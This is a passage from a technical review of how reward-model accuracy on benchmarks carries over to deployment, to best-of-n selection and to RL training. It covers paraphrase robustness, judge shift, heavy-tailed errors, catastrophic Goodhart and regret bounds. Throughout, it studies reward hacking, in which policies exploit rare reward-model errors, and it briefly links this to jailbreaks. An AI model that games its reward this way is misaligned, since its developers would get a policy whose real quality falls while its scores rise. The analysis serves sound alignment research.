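Few users would produce the last edit. The paraphrases are more worrying, because every deployed reward model will have to score familiar content in unfamiliar words. Some of the Skywork model's 16-point drop may come from paraphrases that changed the original meaning, since a Llama model wrote them and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. But changed meanings should lower every reward model's accuracy, and InternLM2-20B lost only 8 points on the same edit, so they probably explain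 no more than about half of the Skywork model's drop.

The edits also changed the ranking of the models. Among the seven reward models that give each response a score, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. A small change was enough to displace the leader, since three of the seven had 92% accuracy on the full set of items before any edit.

A training experiment in the same paper shows a clearer reversal in the ranking of two models. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model in the standard way and another with a penalty for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. The standard model was more accurate on the original Chat items, at 93.6% to the penalized model's 90.5%, but less accurate on the edited ones, at 78.3% to 82.6%. The penalty also reduced the loss of accuracy from edits quite unlike paraphrasing. When each model selected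 the best of 64 responses, a language-model judge generally preferred the penalized model's choices, in up to 59% of cases.

Other tests have found smaller drops in accuracy. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model with 72.3% accuracy on familiar prompts and responses. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered this only to 70.3%, though the underlying language model had seen many languages in pretraining. Replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered accuracy to 65.7%, but not all of that drop is a fault in the reward model, because random words destroy information that a human judge would need.

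DPO trains a policy directly on preference labels, and the policy's own probabilities can then be used to score responses. The survey also reports that these scores lost up to 7% in accuracy on responses from a different policy, more than ordinary reward models did.

### New tasks and new requests

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested the largest set of task changes in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on another, for 69 pairs of datasets. The pretrained model stayed the same (LLaMA-30B in the main experiments, now long out of date), as did the aim of identifying the response that better follows the instruction.

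The distance between topics is a poor guide to how much accuracy a reward model loses. It matters more whether the features that separated good responses from bad ones in training still do so. A reward model trained only on Python programming was still 84% accurate on questions about American history, where the good answer is likewise the competent, helpful one. But a reward model trained on American history was right only 12% of the time when the instruction explicitly called for an unhelpful answer, although the same pretrained model reached 100% when trained on examples of that kind.

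Clymer and colleagues tested length in the same way. They trained on pairs in which the better response was always shorter, then tested on pairs in which it was always longer. Standard fine-tuning gave no improvement over the pretrained model, and the reward model kept favouring short answers even when the longer response was better in 10% of its training pairs. For most of the other changes they examined, as few as 6 examples of the new kind among 650 greatly improved the results. A few examples of a new kind can therefore be enough, but a developer can't rely on that.

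Experiments on smaller models may help identify the harmful changes. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracies of a 13-billion-parameter reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the 30-billion-parameter model. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.74. The largest model was only about ten times the size of the smallest, so it isn't clear how well this works across larger differences in size.

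Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, kept the responses fixed and changed what the user wanted. For each of 1,097 original prompts, language models wrote four responses in contrasting styles. They then wrote a new prompt for each response, meant to make that response the only suitable one of the four. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for the precise legal meaning, and a chatty explanation suits a workshop for teenagers.

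This design removes the advantage of recognising generally good writing. A reward model that ignored the request would rank the four responses the same way for every request. Since each response is the right choice for one request in four, the model would pick the right one 25% of the time and be right on 50% of pairs. The best of the 24 reward models picked the right response 49.3% of the time and was right on 70.0% of pairs. Both figures are well above chance but far below the 90% or more that leading models score on the first RewardBench, though scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Some of RMGAP's labels may also be debatable, because language models did most of the checking and people inspected a random 20% of the items.

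### Accuracy on the line

If each change of prompts or responses affected every reward model similarly, benchmark accuracy would still be a good basis for choosing between models. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained thousands of models, measured each one's accuracy on a test set from its training distribution $D$ and on a test set from another distribution $Q$, and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

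In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, once both accuracies had been transformed with the inverse of the normal distribution function:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D).$$

The transformation stretches the ends of the scale, where accuracy has little room to change. With $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, models with accuracies of 80, 90 and 95% on $D$ would have accuracies of 63, 78 and 87% on $Q$. Every model does worse on $Q$, but the order is the same, and a developer who knew the line could predict a model's accuracy on $Q$ from its accuracy on $D$.

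The line accounted for more than 99% of the variance for several rebuilt versions of well-known image test sets. It also fitted well for satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one task, classifiers had to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Among classifiers with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50% to 95%, and averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The pattern also failed to hold for some kinds of artificial image noise. For photographs of wild animals, pretrained classifiers followed a different line from those trained from scratch.

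The misleading cue suggests why the line might fail. If models differ only in how well they have learned the same features, a single number can describe that difference and should predict their accuracy on both the benchmark and new data. But models A and B use different features, and their benchmark accuracy doesn't show this.

The evidence for reward models is mixed. The models that Malik and colleagues trained in the normal way had closely correlated scores on the two versions of RewardBench, which supports a linear relationship. But models from a single team probably resemble each other more than most models do.

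Results from tests that reverse a cue look more like the tumour data. URM-LLaMa-3-8B and BTRM-Qwen2-7B scored 69.9% and 69.7% on RM-Bench's normal comparisons, but 51.5% and 34.5% on the hard ones. Similarly, the two reward models that scored 95% and 94% on RewardBench's mathematics items scored 73% and 95% after the format swap.

Across the 20 reward models that RM-Bench lists individually, accuracy on easy comparisons and accuracy on hard ones have a correlation of −0.82, or −0.68 without the outlier SOLAR. The negative correlation is probably exaggerated because the list contains only the 20 models with the highest average accuracy. A model that did badly on easy comparisons could only make the list by doing well on hard ones.

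Training methods can also change the order. Clymer and colleagues selected 15 of their 69 shifts for a benchmark, partly because standard fine-tuning generalised badly on them. The table compares three ways of turning the same pretrained model into a reward model. The last column gives each method's gain in accuracy over the untuned model, as a percentage of the accuracy that training on the new kind of data would achieve. The maximum gain is about 48%.

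| Method | Accuracy when the training and test data are of the same kind | Gain on a new kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA (standard fine-tuning of a small set of added weights) | 94% | 4% |
| Mass Mean Shift (a direction found in the model's internal activations) | 86% | 12% |
| Prompt-tuning (training only a learned prefix to the input) | 84% | −1% |

The method with the highest accuracy on familiar data was not the best on new data. Because the 15 shifts were chosen for their difficulty, this result is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen.

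A linear relationship between test error and deployment error is therefore most plausible when the reward models share a training method and dataset, and the same cues remain useful in deployment. Public reward models seldom share a method and dataset. Their developers use many different preference datasets, few of which come from the same source as the benchmark. By contrast, most of Miller and colleagues' classifiers were trained on the same data, drawn from the same distribution as the first test set.

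An alternative is to compare reward models on the cases where they disagree. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They start from a large pool of unlabelled prompts, have a judge settle cases where two reward models disagree, and combine the results into a ranking. This requires few labels, but the disputed cases aren't a random sample, so the results can't give a reward model's overall error rate.

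### A change of judges

In the cases so far, the prompts and responses change but the standard for a good response stays the same. This is called covariate shift, and a reward model that had learned the standard perfectly would make no mistakes under it. If the judges change, the new judges may choose differently between the same responses to the same prompt. A reward model that had learned the original judges' preferences perfectly would then be wrong wherever the new judges disagreed with them.

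Suppose a reward model agrees with the benchmark's judges on 90% of pairs, and new judges agree with the old ones on 70%. If the reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the disagreements between the judges, the earlier formula for noisy labels gives an accuracy of 66% against the new judges' labels. If they are related, the accuracy can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. A reward model that always agreed with the old judges would have an accuracy of 70% against the new judges' labels.

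Whether the labelling rule has changed depends on what information is in the reward model's input. In the example with models A and B, the judges chose the longer answer 80% of the time on the benchmark and 40% in deployment, so an observer who saw only the lengths would think the judges had changed their minds. Given the full text, the rule is the same in both. RMGAP is also a case of covariate shift, because each prompt includes what the user wants. If only the user knew those wishes, no reward model could infer them from the prompt and response, and the change would be in the labelling rule.

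To isolate the effect of the judges, a developer can divide annotators into groups, train a reward model on the labels of all groups but one, and test it on the remaining group. Ouyang and colleagues did this in 2022 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, and found that accuracy was only slightly lower on the held-out annotators' labels. All the annotators worked on the same project with the same instructions, so the result is much weaker evidence about judges with different aims or backgrounds.

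*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger change, using real questions about the arts, lifestyle and society and criteria for what each user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet the user's criteria and one to avoid them. Human raters gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the second about 1.5. The reward models received the question and the responses but, by default, not the user's profile.

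The best result in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash acting as a judge. An 8-billion-parameter model from the second Skywork series scored between 67% and 72%. These scores may seem surprisingly high for models that had no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute them to an overlap between personal criteria and general preferences, which is surely part of the explanation. Raters also scored the rejected responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so a reward model could sometimes choose correctly on general quality alone. Accuracy would probably be lower if the two responses were equally good apart from how well they met the user's criteria.

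Giving the reward model the user's profile makes the hidden difference between users part of its input. However, Ma and colleagues report that adding the raw profile made ordinary reward models less accurate, because their training had not included such information. Four methods designed for personal preferences reached at most 68% accuracy, although the dataset has only one question per user, which puts methods that learn from a user's earlier choices at a disadvantage.

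The judges can also change in effect, even with the same pool of annotators, when deployment gives more weight to some of them than the test set did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a reward model can be highly accurate on held-out preferences and still fail systematically for a minority of raters. Suppose a reward model agrees with 85% of the labels from nine-tenths of the annotators and 45% of the labels from the rest, for a benchmark accuracy of 81%. If the product mainly attracts users who resemble the smaller group, its accuracy in deployment will be close to 45%, which is worse than guessing.

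## Error on responses selected or trained to score highly

Optimisation makes a reward model's mistakes more common in deployment because it favours the responses that the reward model overrates. Best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of responses according to an exact formula, so there is a limit to how much more common a mistake can become, but policy-gradient training has no such fixed limit.

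### How far best-of-n shifts the responses

Let $F(s)$ be the share of the base policy's responses to a prompt that score at most $s$. The highest of $n$ independent scores is at most $s$ only if all of them are, which has probability $F(s)^n$. If the scores are continuous, so that no two responses tie, differentiating gives the density of the selected response relative to the base policy:

$$\frac{\pi_n(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = n\,F\big(r(x,y)\big)^{n-1} \le n.$$

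With $n = 16$, a response with the median score becomes about 2,000 times rarer, one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as common, and one at the very top becomes 16 times as common. If the reward model misjudges 1% of the base policy's responses, it can misjudge at most $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or 14.9%, of the selected responses. This maximum occurs when the misjudged responses have the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to show that a defect confined to the top 1% of scores has little effect until $n$ approaches 100.

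Real responses can tie in score, and a policy can write the same response twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the distribution for a finite set of responses, where the factor is still at most $n$. It also shows that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is only an upper bound. If a policy has two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.7 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The formula is accurate when the same response rarely appears twice among the $n$ draws, as is usual for long answers.

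### Why a KL limit is weaker

Policy-gradient training can raise the probability of the same response at every update. A response that the base policy writes once in a million tries can end up as the only one the new policy writes. A limit on KL divergence restrains this, but much less than best-of-n does. To raise the total probability of a set of responses from $q$ to $a$, a policy needs a divergence of at least

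$$a\log\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-q}.$$

Best-of-16 has a divergence of about 1.8 nats. The table compares the highest probability that best-of-16 can give to a set of responses with the highest that any policy with the same divergence can give.

| Probability under the base policy | Maximum under best-of-16 | Maximum for any policy within 1.8 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 92% |
| 1% | 15% | 55% |
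| 0.01% | 0.16% | 26% |

The difference is greatest for rare responses, and these are also the ones that a test set is least likely to contain.

The effect on the reward model's error depends on a measure of coverage that Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define as

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses is $\varepsilon$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that its average absolute error on the new policy's responses is at most $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon$. For best-of-n with continuous scores, $C$ is $n^2/(2n-1)$, so with $n=16$ the average absolute error is at most $2.9\,\varepsilon$. A policy that raises the probability of a set of responses from 0.01% to 26% has the same KL divergence from the base policy as best-of-16, but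 its $C$ is about 685, so the average absolute error can reach $26\,\varepsilon$.

Huang and colleagues prove that any method that uses an imperfect reward model to choose among the base policy's samples will in some cases fall short of a better policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ measures the base policy's coverage of the better policy. They propose a selection rule that penalises the chi-squared divergence, which equals $C - 1$, and prove that its guarantee does not worsen as $n$ grows.

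### Normal rewards and normal errors

Suppose that the true reward of the base policy's responses has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The learned reward is the true reward plus an independent normal error, also with mean 0 and variance 1. For two random responses, the differences in true and learned reward have a correlation of $\rho = 0.71$, so the reward model ranks

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi} = 75\%$$

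of pairs correctly.

The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77. The learned reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the response that best-of-16 selects has an average learned reward of about 2.50. Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting the increase in learned reward is split between the true reward and the error in proportion to their variances. The variances are equal here, so selection raises the average true reward and the average error from zero to about 1.25 each.

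Ranking accuracy also falls, to about 66% when the reward model compares two responses that best-of-16 selected from separate pools. This is because their learned scores are closer together, while the uncertainty about their true rewards is as large as before.

The table shows best-of-16 results for three reward models, with the variance of the true reward fixed at 1. A developer who knew that scores and true rewards were jointly normal could predict these results from the benchmark. Ranking accuracy determines $\rho$, the correlation between score and true reward, and the average true reward of the selected response is $\rho$ times 1.77.

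| Accuracy on random pairs | Learned reward | True reward | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.71 | 0.55 | 5.17 |
| 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.86 | 1.68 | 0.18 |

The learned reward overstates the gain in every case, but true reward still rises with more selection. With the 75% model, the true reward is 1.77 at $n=100$ and 2.29 at $n=1{,}000$. Over-optimisation, in the sense of a falling true reward, never happens here, so it can't be inevitable for every reward model, although *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall of true reward an inevitable property of best-of-n and similar methods.

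### Rare, very large errors

Suppose the 75% reward model has a rare fault. For one response in a thousand, chosen regardless of quality, it adds a random number between zero and a million to the score. That response almost always gets the highest score, so the selected response is no better than average whenever the pool contains one.

| $n$ | True reward without the fault | True reward with the fault |
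|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

About 0.2% of random pairs contain a faulty response, and the reward model ranks these pairs correctly 50% of the time instead of 75%. The fault lowers overall ranking accuracy from 75% to 74.95%, a drop no ordinary benchmark could detect.

The fault imitates a heavy-tailed error distribution, in which the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the effect of keeping only responses with a learned reward above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the average for unselected responses. An extremely high score then nearly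 always results from an extreme error and is almost no evidence of quality. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward instead grows without bound.

Gui and colleagues classify the outcomes more finely for true rewards that have a maximum, as when an answer is either right or wrong. With normal errors, the true reward from best-of-n approaches the maximum as $n$ grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off between the average and the maximum. With errors from a Student-t distribution, which has heavy tails, it returns to the average. In their simulations of the Student-t case, the true reward started to fall before $n=512$ at every noise level for the four heaviest tails. For the lightest, the decline is slow and would begin only at a larger $n$. The true reward can therefore fall later even if it is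 still rising at the largest $n$ tested.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that best-of-n can keep improving when the tail of the correct responses' scores dominates, so a heavy tail in the learned scores is not in itself a bad sign.

Limiting KL divergence may also fail to prevent this error when the learned reward has a heavy tail. Suppose that the probability that a base-policy response has a learned reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$. The base policy then produces a reward above 1,000 once in a billion responses. If a new policy does so in 1% of responses and otherwise behaves the same, its average learned reward rises by about 15, while its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.15 nats. Raising the threshold to a million and lowering the frequency to one in 100,000 gives the same increase for 0.0003 nats. Kwa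 and colleagues prove that if the base policy's learned rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average learned reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. If the true reward has a light tail, so small a divergence hardly changes its average. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The result proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase the divergence along with the reward. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores were approximately normal. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none that would raise the average reward much without a large divergence. Writing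 the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.03. The search covered a tiny share of possible strings, so it can't rule out rarer faults.

### Errors that depend on quality

Even when errors have light tails, extreme selection for high scores can fail to raise the true reward if the size of the error depends on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. It therefore has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling responses, because their errors can be large enough to lift them above even an excellent response. As selection becomes extreme, the average true reward of the selected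 responses returns to zero.

Selecting the highest-scoring response can even be worse than choosing at random. In some of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the errors were normally distributed but became larger as the true reward fell. In theory, best-of-n then approaches the worst possible response as $n$ grows. In four of the six settings, the true reward of the selected responses was clearly falling by $n=512$, and in the most severe setting they were worse than random ones. One of the failing settings had a ranking accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 75% in the harmless example with normal errors.

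This pattern seems plausible for language models because competent answers tend to resemble each other and the training data, while bad answers can be strange in many ways, so the reward model may be less reliable on bad answers. Gui and colleagues show that the true reward can fall as $n$ grows only if, over some range of scores, average response quality falls as the score rises. Ranking accuracy averages over all scores, so it can stay high even if quality falls near the top.

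### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues ran their gold-reward experiments with GPT-3 models. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They found that the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

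They chose these formulas for their fit to the data, not from a theory. But the best-of-n formula, fitted to data up to $n=1{,}000$, also held when they tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit alone. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Independent normal errors can't explain the eventual fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to errors on responses unlike those in the training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They think ordinary noise mostly reduces $\alpha$, while these errors mostly account for $\beta$.

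Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a fixed amount of data, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold reward for different sizes. More data also helped, but the coefficients did not follow as simple a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

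They suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whether the low loss came from a larger model or from more data. They describe the gold rewards at $n = 1{,}000$ as weak evidence for this. The conditions were unusually favourable, since the reward models shared an architecture, and the training and test comparisons came from the same source and were labelled by the same gold model.

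A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold reward. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between learned and gold reward was nearly the same. A comparison of only two policy sizes is weak evidence for a general rule.

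Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the learned reward at a given divergence but did not improve the gold reward, so the gap between the two grew. The penalty only stopped the policy from moving as far, much as ending training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What later experiments changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curves to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The data are therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall of the curve than for the logarithm in the formula.

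*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* explains the initial rise and adds the number of labels, for which Gao and colleagues had no clean formula. It assumes that the gold rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a policy within $K$ nats of the base policy, an inequality from information theory gives

$$\text{gain in gold reward} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2} \quad\text{for every } t > 0.$$

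Minimizing the right-hand side over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For $K = 1.8$ nats this is about $1.9\sigma$, and best-of-16 with a perfect reward model comes close, at $1.77\sigma$.

The number of comparisons, $M$, sets another ceiling. They involve at most $2M$ responses, and in this theory they give no information about any other response. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at most pick the best of about $2pM$ normal draws. The two ceilings together give

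$$\text{gain in gold reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The distance a developer lets the policy move should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels. This advice is hard to turn into a number because nobody can directly measure $p$, which stands in for how well labels generalise from one prompt to another. The theory also ignores the features that labelled and unlabelled responses share.

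The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with up to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward under best-of-n grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% when $M$ increases 500-fold. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990 of the variance explained, compared with 0.992), so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The tests optimised responses only by best-of-n and by reweighting sampled responses, so they don't show whether the law holds for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

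### Low error and high regret

The curves describe particular reward models, but Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove results about any reward model in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For any given data distribution, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. How low the error must be depends on the distribution, and for any fixed error level, some distributions permit high regret.

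Lukas Fluri gives the formal definitions in a summary on the website LessWrong. Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts and responses on which the reward model has low error. The error of a learned reward $\hat r$ is its average absolute distance from the true reward $r$ under $D$, divided by the range of $r$. $D$ is safe for an error level $\varepsilon$ and a regret level $L$ if every reward model with error at most $\varepsilon$ leads only to policies with regret below $L$. A single bad reward model is enough to make $D$ unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. For any $L$ above 0, the positive result is

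$$\text{for every } D \text{ that covers all responses, there is an } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ such that } D \text{ is safe.}$$

The negative result applies if there is a policy with regret of at least $L$ whose responses can be rare in the data:

$$\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0, \text{ there is a } D \text{ such that } D \text{ is unsafe.}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, and that 99% of the data are good responses and 1% are bad. The reward model can rank the bad response at least as high as the good one only if its errors on the two add up to at least 1. The smallest average error that allows this is 0.01, which comes from overrating the bad response by 1. An average error of 0.009 therefore guarantees that the policy picks the good response.

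An error limit of 0.009 is no longer safe if only 0.5% of the responses in the data are bad. A reward model that gives the good response its correct score of 1 and the bad one a score of 1.5 has an average error of only 0.0075, but the policy that maximises the learned reward always picks the bad response, so its regret is 1. Requiring an error below 0.005 would make these data safe, but data with even fewer bad responses would still be unsafe.

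For a single prompt, Fluri and colleagues' general condition is that $D$ is safe if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt2}\,\min_y D(y).$$

They prove that this bound is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the best possible one, so the required error depends on the rarest response. A language model can write so many different responses to a prompt that the rarest must have a tiny probability, and no developer could measure or achieve an error as low as the bound then requires.

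Sometimes no data distribution is safe. If a prompt has one good response and 100 worthless ones, at least one of the worthless responses must make up 1% of the data or less. A reward model can rate that response as highly as the good one while keeping its average error within 1%. Fluri suggests in a summary that harmful answers written in many unusual styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, could create the same problem for a chatbot.

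### Why a KL penalty does not remove the problem

Fluri and colleagues prove that training with a KL penalty gives a policy with lower regret than the starting policy if the data cover every response, the error is low enough, and the starting policy isn't already optimal for the penalised true reward. But for any fixed error level and penalty, high regret is still possible if the responses of some worst policy are rare enough in the data. They prove a version of this second result for RLHF in which the training responses come from the starting policy. High regret is then possible if every prompt has a sufficiently bad response that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to write.

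The reason is visible in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\tau$, which Beirami and colleagues also use:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Suppose the starting policy writes a worthless response once in a million tries and otherwise writes responses worth 1, which the reward model scores correctly. With $\tau = 0.1$, the new policy writes the worthless response 90% of the time if the reward model scores it 2.6 instead of 0. The average error on the starting policy's responses is only 0.0000026. If the response were a million times rarer, a mistake of 4.0 would have the same effect on the new policy, and the average error would be about $4\times10^{-12}$. As the response becomes rarer, the mistake needed for this effect grows only logarithmically, while the response's weight in the average error falls in proportion to its probability.

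The example requires a score far above any correct one. If the reward model's scores always lie between 0 and 1, the formula can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$. With $\tau=0.1$ this is about 22,000, so the worthless response's probability could reach at most 2.2%. Bounding the scores therefore lets the KL penalty limit how much more common a response can become, although the limit is loose. Best-of-16 would return the worthless response at most 16 times in a million, whatever its score. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that bounding it can introduce errors if some outcomes really are extremely good or bad.

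### From the worst case to ordinary practice

Fluri and colleagues' negative results prove that a low average error can't guarantee a good policy without further information about where the errors are. They don't establish how likely training is to produce a harmful reward model. In a summary of the work, Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case and leaves open how many real failures have this cause. A network that scores ordinary harmful answers correctly may well give low scores to strange versions of them too, since it learns features that many responses share.

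For an error to affect the policy, training also has to sample the overrated response. The theorems assume that the policy fully optimises the learned reward, but policy-gradient training may never sample a very rare response. The risk is greater when many similar responses are overrated to different degrees, because training can then move towards the most overrated ones in small steps, as it can when a reward model favours excessive length.

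Fluri and colleagues suggest that their results may explain jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to do what its developers trained it to refuse. This is plausible because many users search for such prompts, so finding them doesn't depend on the policy's own sampling. But jailbreaks are weak evidence for this explanation, because a policy can also fail on an unusual prompt when the reward model would have scored its response correctly.

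Measurements of best-of-$n$ suggest that severe failures are uncommon at moderate $n$. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a learned reward model and a task with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. Failures among the highest-scoring responses were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also used four reward models to select from up to 256 answers to mathematics problems. None showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy when it received both the question and the answer. When one model received only the answer, accuracy on the harder set of problems peaked at $n=4$ and was 6 percentage points lower at $n=256$.

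Other reward models do fail in normal use. Using a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as $n$ increased. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern for standard best-of-n. The reassuring results also cover only a limited range of $n$. The invented fault that affects one response in a thousand would lower the true reward by only about 3% at $n=32$, but by more than 60% at $n=1{,}000$.

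## How well benchmark scores predict the policy that results

In theory, an accurate reward model can produce a worse policy than an inaccurate one, and only experiments can show how often this happens. The usual method is to optimise the same starting policy separately against several reward models and check whether those with better benchmark scores produced better policies.

These experiments measure policy quality, not deployment error, and one can improve while the other worsens. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, best-of-16 raised the average true reward by 1.25, while the reward model's accuracy on selected responses fell from 75% to 66%. A benchmark could therefore predict policy quality well but deployment error poorly.

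| Experiment | Reward models | Starting policy | Optimiser | Measure of the policy | Correlation with benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama-3 8B Instruct | Best-of-1,280 | Share of possible gain in gold reward | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama-3 8B Instruct | PPO | Share of possible gain in gold reward | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Best-of-16 | Average score on seven tests | 0.87 (Pearson) |
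| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | Average score on nine tests | Rises, then levels off |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters | RLOO | Gain in gold reward | −0.2 to 0.3 (Spearman) |

A Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line. A Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks, so it is 1 if the better-scoring reward model always gives the better policy.

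### Best-of-n sampling

The regret formula given earlier requires the best policy within a given KL distance, which nobody can compute. Wen and colleagues therefore used the share of the possible gain that the imperfect reward model achieves,

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\pi$ and $\pi^\star$ are the policies obtained by optimising the imperfect reward and the gold reward with the same settings. If the gold reward gives a gain of 2.0 and the imperfect reward model a gain of 1.5, the share is 0.75.

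They measured accuracy on RewardBench and then used its 2,733 distinct prompts for optimisation. The Spearman correlation of 0.75 is fairly high, but reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different policies. To see how useful accuracy is for choosing a reward model, they took the most accurate one for each gold reward and scored its policy by the reciprocal of its rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third). The average was 0.63, compared with 0.31 for choosing at random from nine reward models.

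The conditions favoured a high correlation, because the ten reward models differed only in their share of flipped labels. Random flips mostly add noise, but real reward models also differ in systematic biases, such as a preference for long answers. The 90 pairs of gold and imperfect reward come from only ten models, so they are far from 90 independent observations. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of flipping labels, the correlation was much lower than when they varied the underlying language model. They suggest this was because the reward models were too similar to tell apart.

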